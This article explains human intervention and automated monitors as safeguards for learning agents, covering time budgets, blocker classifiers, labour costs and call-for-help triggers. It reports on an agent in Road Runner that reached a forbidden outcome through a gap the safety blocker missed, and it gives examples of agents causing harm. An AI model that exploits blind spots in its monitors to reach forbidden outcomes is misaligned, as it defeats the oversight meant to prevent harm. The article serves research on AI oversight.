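# Human intervention as a safeguard for learning agents: when an operator can step in and what the operator needs to see

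## Operators, learning agents and the time available to step in

Human intervention is a safety measure in which a person, called the operator, watches an automatic system and can block its actions, correct it, take over from it or switch it off. It matters most for learning agents, which are systems that choose actions and change how they choose them in response to experience or correction. A learning agent may be a robot arm, a car or a program that works on someone's computer. An intervention is any act by which the operator replaces, blocks or halts what the agent would have done. For example, a safety driver intervenes by grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car, and an office worker intervenes by refusing to let a program send an email.

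### Learning by trial and error

A wheeled robot carries parcels across a warehouse to a loading dock, where the floor ends in a one-metre drop. Several times a second, the robot reads its sensors and acts. The state is its situation at that moment (position, speed, load), and the action is what it does next, such as steering left or speeding up. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given state. A policy can be a lookup table or a function with millions of adjustable numbers. It can also include chance, so that the same state leads to a left turn nine times in ten and a right turn once. After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing. The designers might give it ten points for each delivered parcel and deduct a little for every second.

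These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a trade-off that every such agent faces. The agent has to exploit what has worked so far to get any reward, but it also has to explore, i.e. try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it may settle on a poor policy and never find a better one. The warehouse robot explores by driving new routes, some of which run along the edge of the dock.

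The designers can attach a penalty to falling off, say minus 1,000 points, but that does not prevent the robot from falling. It learns from a record of each state, the action it took, the reward it received and the state that followed. Until that record includes a fall, or something close to one, the robot's estimates do not distinguish the edge from the rest of the floor, and the route along the edge may even look attractive because it is short. As Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error*, such an agent, without prior knowledge, avoids a harmful action only after trying it or a similar one. An agent with a model of how its actions affect the world can predict a fall without suffering one, provided the model is right about the edge.

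The lesson can also arrive late. The agent does not aim at the next reward alone but at a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a robot that acts every tenth of a second with γ at 0.95, which gives it a horizon of about 2 seconds. If the robot stacks a parcel badly and the parcel falls on someone a minute later, the penalty comes 600 steps after the mistake, and discounting shrinks it to less than a trillionth of its size. Designers usually set γ closer to 1 for this reason, but then the agent has to work out which of 600 actions caused the accident.

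A robot can fall in a simulator without damage, so how much protection an agent needs while exploring depends on where it trains. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. Training entirely in simulation needs no protection, but an agent that keeps learning in the real world does, even after a good start in the simulator, because it still meets situations outside the region that its developers know to be safe. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, compare such a robot to an infant that puts harmful objects in its mouth while a parent stands by, letting most experiments run and stepping in for a few. Likewise, an operator may tolerate slow deliveries and scratched paint during training, but not a catastrophe, an outcome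 the operator would not accept even once.

### Ways of stepping in

The earliest an operator can intervene is before the agent acts, when it proposes an action and waits for approval. The operator has time, but must work out what would happen from the proposal alone. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of industrial software that reads pressure sensors and recommends replacing a pump. Before the repair order goes out, someone has to judge whether the pump is about to fail and whether replacing it is worth the money. False alarms are common when a plant has just installed such a system, so the operator will often reject the recommendation.

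An operator can block a single dangerous action and leave the agent in control of the rest. The operator has to watch constantly, because the agent does not wait for approval. There must also be a safe action to replace the blocked one. Standing still is safe for the warehouse robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

Taking over is harder because the operator now has to do the task. A driver parking a car by hand assesses the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds, according to Herrmann's figures. An operator who takes the wheel must match that pace immediately, perhaps after an hour of doing nothing. The controls can also make takeover difficult. If a remote arm normally copies the position of a handle, but has moved under computer control while the handle stayed still, their positions will not match at takeover and the arm may jerk.

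Pausing requires much less of the operator, because the only thing to plan is when to resume. Herrmann describes a driver who sees a group of preschool children approaching, halts the automatic parking and lets it continue once they have passed. But like blocking, pausing helps only where standing still is safe.

The last kind of intervention is stopping the system for good, which takes almost no skill but does take resolve. An emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to avoid the button and let the process run, as Herrmann observes. Herrmann doesn't count an emergency stop as intervention, a term he reserves for temporary changes after which the automatic system carries on. A wider definition that includes both is more useful for preventing harm, since an operator facing a catastrophe may need either one.

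Herrmann also ranks interventions by mental effort. Pausing takes the least, taking over takes a little more, and changing the system's rules or thresholds takes more still. Herrmann based the ranking on a psychological theory of how people plan and check their actions, not on measurements of operators at work. The ranking reflects how much planning an intervention takes, not how quickly the operator must act. Braking hard, for example, takes hardly any planning but may have to happen within a second.

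Unless an intervention stops the agent for good, it ends with handing control back, and this step can also go wrong. Many trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When cars merge closely in front of the truck, the assistant can brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off at motorway entrances and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so. Drivers then don't have to remember to switch it on, but it may come back on at the wrong moment, because the timer can run out while the danger is still there.

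With a learning agent, the operator also has to check whether the policy has changed since the intervention. If it hasn't, the same state will tend to produce the same action. An operator who steers the warehouse robot away from the edge and hands back control half a metre further along may have to intervene again.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first visible sign of danger and the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. The operator must notice the sign, decide what to do and act, and the machine must respond, all within that time. If these four steps together take longer than the budget, the intervention comes too late, even if the decision was sound.

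A vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, 100 / 10, which is 10 metres. The brakes must therefore grip before the vehicle has covered the first 20 metres, and at 10 metres per second that leaves 2 seconds. In general, for a distance d, a speed v and a braking rate a:

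time budget = d/v − v/(2a)

The first term is the time until impact if nobody brakes, here 3 seconds. The second is the amount subtracted for braking, here 1 second. In the remaining 2 seconds, the operator must notice the danger, decide to brake and press the pedal, and the brakes must begin to grip. For an operator in a control room, the 2 seconds must also cover the delays in receiving the video and sending the command. If each delay is 0.3 seconds, together they use nearly a third of that time.

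Missing the deadline by a little is expensive. If the brakes grip after 2.5 seconds instead of 2, the vehicle has 5 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, still 70 per cent of its original speed. The budget also shrinks quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time budget with the obstacle 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5.5 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 2 s |
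| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 0.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | none |

At 15 metres per second the operator has half a second to step in, which is very little time to understand what is happening and react. At 20 metres per second, braking cannot prevent the collision. The agent's mistake in that case was its speed, which it chose before the obstacle came into view. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if an action taken just before it can still avert it. The collision at 10 metres per second is locally avoidable, but the one at 20 is not if the vehicle has no room to swerve. An operator could then prevent it only by objecting earlier, when the vehicle appeared to be driving along an empty road.

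Deleting a file, by contrast, can leave the operator no time to step in. Suppose a software agent is tidying a disk and issues a command to erase a folder that holds the only copy of someone's accounts. The computer may finish the job in milliseconds, so the operator sees no sign of danger until the command is already running or the folder is gone. To prevent the loss, the operator has to approve the deletion beforehand, with the agent waiting for as long as the operator needs. A backup also helps by making the deletion reversible, but it can't reverse a payment or an email to a customer.

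In the vehicle, however, the operator could not approve each action instead of watching. The car makes two to ten steering corrections a second and could not drive if it had to wait for permission each time. The kind of intervention that is possible depends on how fast the harm develops and whether the agent can wait.

### From undersea vehicles to four views

People supervised automated machines before learning agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the operator's performance depends on the degree of automation. It covered supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short stretches while a person gives it instructions, monitors it and takes over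 when necessary. Engineers of the time distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on a task together, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other, as when an operator intervenes and takes the task back from the computer.

The machines of that period followed instructions that people had stored in them, and did so the same way each day. An operator who had learned where such a machine failed could keep using that knowledge. A learning agent's policy changes, so the operator's knowledge of its weak points goes out of date. The agent may also learn from the operator's corrections, in which case each intervention affects its later behavior as well as preventing the immediate harm.

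Researchers and engineers disagree about how far to trust this safeguard. Some think an operator should watch the agent and decide when to step in. Others think the agent or a monitoring program should call the operator when needed, because constant watching takes too much human labour on complex tasks. A third group thinks developers should make the agent safe before anyone has to step in. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by holding the agent to its safety limits under each of a set of guesses about how the world behaves. A fourth group thinks people are too slow and inattentive for a safe design to rely on them at all.

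The views can overlap in practice. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing a robot's falls during training, which fits the third view, but it also states that complete safety still requires human supervision and emergency stops, among other measures.

The views differ on three questions. The first is what a display must show for the operator to have situation awareness (to perceive what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next) while some of the time budget is left. The second is whether training on an operator's corrections makes interventions rarer, so that constant watching is needed only for a time and not for as long as the agent runs. The third is what an agent learns from being overridden. It may learn to keep away from the edge of the dock, or it may learn a policy that is safe only while somebody is ready to intervene.

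## The case for an operator who watches and blocks

The main argument for letting a person see every action an agent proposes and block the bad ones, wherever this is feasible, is that the person doesn't have to define danger first. An operator can stop a warehouse robot at the edge of a loading dock, but a program that does the same job needs a designer to list the dangers in advance, such as the edge, a wet floor, or a forklift backing out of an aisle. Saunders and colleagues argue that such hand-written rules don't scale to complex settings because accidents there are too diverse, and they let the operator decide, case by case, what counts as a catastrophe.

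The operator can also prevent a kind of harm that the agent has never encountered. Even someone on their first day in the warehouse knows that a one-metre drop can damage a robot. Without an operator, the agent might learn this only by falling.

That knowledge could also come from a simulator or from copying a careful human, but Saunders and colleagues see gaps in both. Simulators are poor at predicting how people will adapt to a machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent that copies a human starts out much safer than one that acts at random, but it will sometimes deviate from what the human would do, and further trial and error can bring dangerous actions back. A shield (an automatic check that removes unsafe actions) protects only against dangers that somebody has described to it. Operators have weaknesses too, such as lapses of attention, but they can react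 to a danger that nobody has described.

The operator also doesn't need much skill, provided the catastrophe is locally avoidable. They have to see that it is imminent and know one action that averts it. For example, a person who can't win a video game can still keep an agent out of a forbidden corner of the screen.

### The 2017 experiment

Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). At each time step, the operator sees the current state and the action the agent proposes. The operator lets a safe action through, but blocks a catastrophic one and substitutes a safe action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward, which teaches it not to propose that action again.

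No operator can watch and block for millions of steps. While the operator works, the computer therefore records each state and proposed action, and whether the operator blocked it. The researchers then pause the agent and train a classifier, called the blocker, to imitate these decisions. Once the blocker does well on decisions it was not trained on, it takes over from the operator. A false alarm blocks a useful action, but a miss lets a catastrophe through, so the researchers favoured false alarms. A designer can start with a blocker that stops any action with even a slight chance of catastrophe, then relax it until the agent can learn the task.

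The agents learned to play three Atari games from the images on the screen. A character's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Substitute for a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
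| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The researchers chose all of these because the agent can avoid them by changing what it does just beforehand. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, often results from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing on the screen looked urgent.

Two of the researchers acted as operators. They watched every frame for about four hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up, and then the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under the blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still became good players, although blocking could have interfered with learning by changing the game they experienced. For example, an agent could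 press "down" and see the paddle go up. The blocked agents also improved faster than agents that only received penalties.

The operator was needed for only four hours because the researchers started some episodes of Space Invaders with the agent in the centre or on the right of the screen. The agent normally starts on the left, and when the operator stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier. For many episodes it never went near the other two, and the researchers estimated that an operator would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect examples of the agent shooting them. Changing the starting position is easy in a game, but with a real machine it means deliberately placing an untrained agent next to each danger.

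The Pong blocker also worked on new agents. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different networks, one that used a different learning algorithm and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe without preventing the agents from mastering the game. Four hours of a person's time had produced a safeguard that the researchers could reuse, although the danger was very simple.

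### How an agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Agents often discover that the bird can repeat part of the first level by dying at the right moment, which earns more points than playing the harder second level. The reward therefore favored dying on the first level, the outcome that the operator had forbidden.

The first version of the blocker seemed to work, since deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate had climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. When Saunders and colleagues watched the videos, they saw the bird run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker had stopped the usual way of dying but presumably failed to recognise this one, because it looked unlike the examples from the first hours. The agent could find this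 gap without knowing that a blocker existed, because it tried actions at random and training reinforced those that got past the blocker and scored points.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is still one death in every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over another 16 million, which is inadequate if even one would be unacceptable.

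The blocker failed here. A person would probably have recognised a coyote closing in at the top of the screen as easily as anywhere else, but by then nobody was watching. This is a fair argument for constant watching, although the scheme relied on the blocker to keep the human workload manageable. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the operator back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour shifts. That would have helped only if someone had noticed the shift before the bird reached the corner.

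### Why a penalty alone did not work

The researchers also tested penalties as an alternative to a blocker, which an agent may be able to get past. An operator first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions, as before. The blocking then stopped, but the agent still received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score in an episode, so no later gain could make up for it. In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut every reward to plus or minus 1, which makes the comparison weaker. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

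Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains only safe play, and continued training gradually overwrites what it learned about the zone. Eventually the agent enters the zone again, takes the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

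A less worrying possible explanation was that the agent's policy was partly random, so the remaining attempts may have been rare unlucky draws. To test this, the researchers counted how many catastrophes the Pong agent attempted per episode, with the blocker still in place and with randomness and learning switched on or off.

| | Learning on (rate 0.0001) | Learning off (rate 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent draws its action by chance | 0.012 | 0.003 |
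| The agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness alone raised the rate of attempts to enter the zone. Switching off learning alone cut the attempts to a quarter, and removing both stopped them entirely. So the agent kept returning mainly because it kept learning, which made it forget to avoid the zone. The blocker does not forget in this way because its training is over.

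In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a different algorithm and also found that they kept causing catastrophes after their performance had levelled off. The researchers then stored safe and dangerous experiences separately, so that the dangerous ones would not drop out of training. Agents trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes, even in tasks where the blocker was of little use. This suggests that the 2017 blocker was partly making up for a weakness in how agents learned. Separate storage also addresses that weakness, but it can't help with harms the agent hasn't yet encountered.

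### The labour formula

The total time C that an operator spends watching is the time t needed to judge one observation multiplied by the number of observations. Most of these are safe, but the blocker also needs examples of catastrophic actions. Suppose it needs N of them, and only one observation in ρ is catastrophic. The operator then has to sit through ρ × N observations, which gives the formula of Saunders and colleagues:

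C = t × ρ × N

In Pong the operator took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The forbidden zone was so simple that 120 examples were enough, and the untrained agent blundered into it all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the operator had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken far longer:

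0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

Teaching a classifier that the bottom of the screen is off limits would take an operator 110 days of work around the clock, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

The safer the agent, the longer the operator has to wait for each example. An agent that learns quickly can make this worse, because it stops making the mistakes needed to train the blocker. The operator also has to watch for longer when dangers appear late. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the character can die by walking off a ledge, an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the operator would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break.

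Saunders and colleagues assume a person needs at least a tenth of a second per observation, so people can't get much faster and savings have to come from watching less. In Space Invaders, the operator labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. At that rate, watching every frame would have taken 500 hours. Saunders and colleagues give 125 hours, which fits if each labelled frame stood for four frames of play, as the agent's settings suggest. On either figure, the blocker saved the operator nearly all of that time.

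### Fewer labels and a longer view

Collecting labels from an agent that explores more widely can reduce the number needed. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn a model of how its actions change the world, then use that model to plan. They tested it in small grid worlds with squares of fire or water to avoid. After 1,000 steps of human labelling in the water world, a blocker trained on the planning agent matched the operator's decisions 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for one trained on an ordinary agent. With the blockers in place, the planning agent caused 22 catastrophes in the water world and the ordinary agent caused 157. In the fire world, they caused 7 and 54 respectively.

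Planning itself accounts for part of the gain, because even without a blocker the planning agent caused fewer catastrophes than the ordinary one. This blocker had caught every dangerous action in a test on a fixed set of examples, but that performance evidently did not carry over to training, where 22 catastrophes still occurred.

Xu and colleagues addressed catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. In one of their simulations, a puck slides towards a target and must keep out of a black area in the middle. The puck can stop within one step in the easy version, but in the hard version its brakes are so weak that stopping from full speed takes about 13 steps. A blocker that judges one action at a time succeeds in the easy version but acts too late in the hard one, like the operator of a vehicle that is going too fast when an obstacle appears.

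Their remedy is to have the program look ahead before each action. It uses a learned model of the world to predict where the current policy will lead over the next several steps, and the blocker rates each predicted state. If the danger exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and searches for a safe action. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck world. It also reduced them in three harder simulations, one with a two-jointed arm and two with a four-legged walker, where the step-by-step blocker did poorly. The method has to look far enough ahead to cover the stopping distance, so the designer must know something about the task. Its predictions also depend on the accuracy of the learned model.

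Here the operator only has to mark contact with the obstacle as a catastrophe, and the model predicts it in advance. Labelling took a tenth of a second per observation and three to five hours per task. To keep it that short, Xu and colleagues hid the collision penalty from the agent so that it would keep colliding, and sometimes started it right beside the obstacle. Both methods lower ρ, but they make sense only where collisions are harmless.

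### Is there time to block?

An operator can watch and block in the real world only if events move slowly enough for a person to step in. Robot arms usually do. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two arms trained to insert plugs and hang up spoons, on which a single action moved the tool at most about a centimetre along each axis. The operator can often freeze an arm, too. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for training an arm with physical guidance, holding down a button pauses the policy so that the operator can move the arm by hand or with a controller. The software first resets its target position to the arm's actual position, which reduces the jerk at takeover but doesn't guarantee a limit on the force.

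Nobody can approve every action a car or drone takes. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) had people oversee a simulated drone as it learned to land on a small platform. The drone chose 10.5 actions a second, or one every 95 milliseconds, which is less than the tenth of a second a person needs to judge one. Instead of approving each action, the operator watched the video and held down a joystick trigger to override the drone. Several bad actions will get through before anyone can pull a trigger, so this method protects the drone only if no short run of actions is catastrophic. For a car, too, we can claim only that the operator sees where the actions are leading, not that the operator sees every proposed action.

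A software agent can wait for the operator, but waiting slows its learning, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the slowdown may make the scheme impractical. An agent that issues 1,000 commands an hour leaves the operator 3.6 seconds to review each one. If the operator takes 30 seconds, the same 1,000 commands take more than eight hours.

### Can the operator recognise the harm and avert it?

An operator watching a robot arm can usually see a collision coming, but pressure and slipping are hard to see. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a late intervention may rescue an object and still come after a dangerous contact. Resetting the software does not repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

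People are good at recognising danger on the road. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real vehicle without a hand-written reward. Whenever the human took over, the program gave the human's action a value of 1 and the agent's own action a value of −1, and it spread these values to the situations in between. Averting harm is harder than recognising danger, because the operator has less time to act at higher speeds and no single action is always a safe replacement for the agent's, as "up" is in Pong.

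A software agent waits for the operator's approval, so the operator can avert almost any harm by refusing the command that would cause it. But that command may look harmless. Suppose an agent copies a settings file that contains a password into a project folder, and 50 steps later asks to publish the folder. Refusing would prevent the leak, but the operator sees only a routine request.

Software has the advantage that it can often return to a saved snapshot, as Luo and colleagues note. If the agent works in a copy that the operator can restore, most commands need no approval, and the operator can concentrate on the few that restoring a backup can't undo.

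### What the labour costs now

Recent training times for robot arms are far shorter than 110 days. Liu and colleagues measured how long an arm had to train with HIL-SERL, a method in which a person watches and corrects the robot, before it succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. The arm needed 6 minutes of training to insert a USB plug and 70 minutes to hang up a spoon. However, each time is for a single task with the objects in one fixed arrangement, and Liu and colleagues still regard the person as the bottleneck because of fatigue, uneven response times and cost.

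*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five other tasks under the same method, a person controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of the time steps, and for about half of them when the robot was folding a towel. It argues that most of this effort goes into helping robots that are stuck rather than stopping robots that are about to do damage. A program that detected stalled progress and steered the arm back to a promising position cut the human share to 14.6 per cent, while the average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent.

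*Q-OIL* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation, where eight people supervised a robot in training and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, judged by how well the final policy would do after each action. That is a weak result for people as teachers, but it is little guide to their value as a safeguard, because someone who picks a mediocre way to hold a tool may still reliably stop the arm from hitting a colleague. None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions the operators caught.

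Programs can take over much of the teaching. Liu and colleagues replaced the human corrections with automatic ones based on a single demonstration, and the arm learned at least as fast as with a person in five of six tasks, but a person still had to mark whether attempts had succeeded. Luo and colleagues warn more generally that total human work can grow even as takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to decide when to intervene, make the correction and return control, but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. Someone must still be there to take over, so the hours spent watching won't necessarily fall along with the hours spent intervening.

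For a car, those hours are the main expense, because a safety driver costs about as much as an ordinary driver for as long as the car is learning. A blocker could shorten that time, but it would need examples of emergencies, which are rare. If one occurred every 1,000 hours, collecting the 120 examples that sufficed for Pong would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work. A large fleet could divide those hours among its cars, though a blocker for traffic would surely need more examples than one for Pong.

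Software agents can take a very large number of actions. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, though any moderator could have recognised each one as offensive. Saunders and colleagues believe live monitoring could have prevented this, but they also say that having people watch every action of such systems is prohibitively expensive.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked whether an agent can ever need less supervision without becoming dangerous. In their mathematical model, the agent may ask a mentor what to do at any step, and it can assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They proved that this assumption isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe,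 even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. A rule like "keep the paddle away from the bottom" is simple enough, but an office worker's sense of which folders are safe to publish may not be, and two folders can look alike when only one of them contains a password.

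## The case for letting the agent call the operator

As the labour formula shows, an operator who watches everything spends nearly all of the time seeing nothing go wrong, and even more of it as the agent gets safer. The alternative is a machine-gated system, in which the operator can do something else until the agent or a monitoring program calls, unlike a human-gated system, in which the operator decides when to step in.

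The argument gets stronger as the number of machines grows. One person can't watch 40 cars at once but can respond to 40 cars that each send one short question an hour. An agent can also use information that never appears on the operator's screen. For example, designers can train several copies of a robot's policy and compare the actions they propose. If those actions differ widely, something may be wrong, even if the arm looks steady on video.

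The drawback is that nobody may be watching when the agent fails to call for help. A machine-gated system is therefore only as reliable as its trigger, the rule that decides when to call.

### Disagreement, novelty and irreversible mistakes

One reason to call is that the agent is about to do something an expert would not do. Zhang and Cho (2016) used this idea in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which introduced a method called SafeDAgger. In a racing simulator, one neural network learned to drive from images by copying an expert. A second network learned to predict when the first would depart too far from the expert, measured by the squared distance between their actions:

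‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ

Here π(s) is the learner's action in state s, π*(s) is the expert's action and τ is the threshold. Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025, so a steering difference of more than 0.05 is enough by itself to exceed it. Whenever the second network predicted a gap larger than τ, the expert drove, and only those stretches went into the next round of training. The expert had much less to label than under DAgger, an earlier method that asks for the expert's action in every state the learner visits.

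The expert was a program that could read exact positions from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether a person could respond in time. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. Two good drivers may disagree widely about which side of an obstacle to pass on, even though both choices are safe. Next to a wall, a tiny difference in steering can cause a crash.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot calls the operator when either novelty or risk passes its threshold. The method measures novelty by how much copies of the policy disagree. Risk is high when the robot seems unlikely to complete the task from its current state. The robot takes control back once the risk has fallen and the operator is doing roughly what the robot would have done.

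ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds according to how often the operator is willing to step in. If the operator will deal with about 1 per cent of states, it sets each threshold at the level that only 1 per cent of recent states exceeded. In a test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the people's by 58 per cent. This is good evidence that letting robots call the operator frees people for other work, but weaker evidence about safety, because "risk" here means failing at the task, and a robot can complete its task while injuring someone.

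In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had the agent call the operator when it reached a state it could not get out of by itself, such as after pushing an object off a table. A classifier learns to recognise these irreversible states from a few labels given by a person. Once the object is on the floor, every later state is irreversible until someone picks it up, so the person only has to find the moment when it fell. They can check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the fall, and so on, which takes about ten labels for a recording of 1,000 steps.

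In simulated tasks, the method needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, and the agent learned to avoid irreversible states. But the agent calls the operator only after making a mistake. The call is useful if the operator can undo the mistake, for example by putting a block back on the table, but useless if the mistake is catastrophic.

### A program that also makes the correction

These triggers all bring in a person. *UniIntervene*, the program that more than halved the human share of control on a robot arm, corrects the robot itself. It estimates how far the task has progressed, as a value V between 0 and 1, and looks for stalls over the last eight steps:

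R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ), for i = 0 to 7

ΔVᵢ is the change in V during the step i steps ago. Each step should raise V by at least 0.005. Any shortfall increases R, and recent steps count most. The program converts R into a score between 0 and 1 and intervenes when the score reaches 0.5, which happens at R = 0. Suppose the arm is at V = 0.4 and has made no progress for eight steps. The weights add up to about 5.7, so R is 0.6 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.017, and the program intervenes. If V had risen by 0.01 at every step, R would be about −0.017 and the arm would keep control.

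A low V alone would be a poor trigger, because V often dips briefly when the arm touches something or adjusts its grip. In a test on two tasks, removing the trend calculation raised the human share of control from 11.1 to 16.9 per cent. When the trigger fires, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 past situations for a similar one, looks up a better position the robot reached from there, and steers the robot towards it.

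The detector scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the right moments it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A rival that looked for failures in images scored only 0.33 on a task of inserting a memory module, where a near miss looks almost like success. However, Deng and colleagues trained their detector on moments that a rule had marked as stalls or drops in V, so a high score doesn't mean that it recognises dangers such as a robot making steady progress towards a collision.

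*UniIntervene* learns its trigger before training starts and then keeps it fixed, although the robot's policy keeps changing. *UniIntervene++* learns during training instead. At each decision point, it chooses between three controllers: the robot's own policy, one that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and a structured program that approaches, grips and moves the object. It picks the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting a small penalty for help and for long corrections. It hands back control by choosing the robot's own policy.

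A program like this could come to rely on the help without ever detecting that the policy had improved. It therefore regularly tests the policy without help for a set window of steps. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row the next window gets longer, and after a safety failure it gets shorter. On a task where the arm transfers a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

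Averaged over five tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77 per cent of steps, compared with 54 per cent with HIL-SERL's human corrections. Some form of intervention, nearly all of it automatic, was still in control for 56 per cent of training steps, so the robot did not become independent to the same degree. The comparison also depends on the set-up. With HIL-SERL, people controlled half of the towel-folding steps in the *UniIntervene* experiments and more than three quarters in the later experiments.

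The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and a person was in control for 0.3 per cent of that time, or about 24 seconds. The program decides when routine corrections happen, but calling a person is not one of its three choices. People took over mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states, and they had to notice those states themselves.

### Most calls are false alarms

Any trigger for rare dangers runs into a base-rate problem. Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the safe ones. Over a million steps, the results are:

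| | Detector calls | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous steps | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe steps | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 calls, 99 (about 1 per cent) are real. An operator who always answered "carry on" without looking would be right 99 times in 100. If the agent takes ten steps a second, a call arrives every ten seconds on average, which saves the operator little effort compared with watching continuously. In practice alarms tend to come in clusters, because neighbouring steps look alike, so there would be fewer separate calls, but most would still be false.

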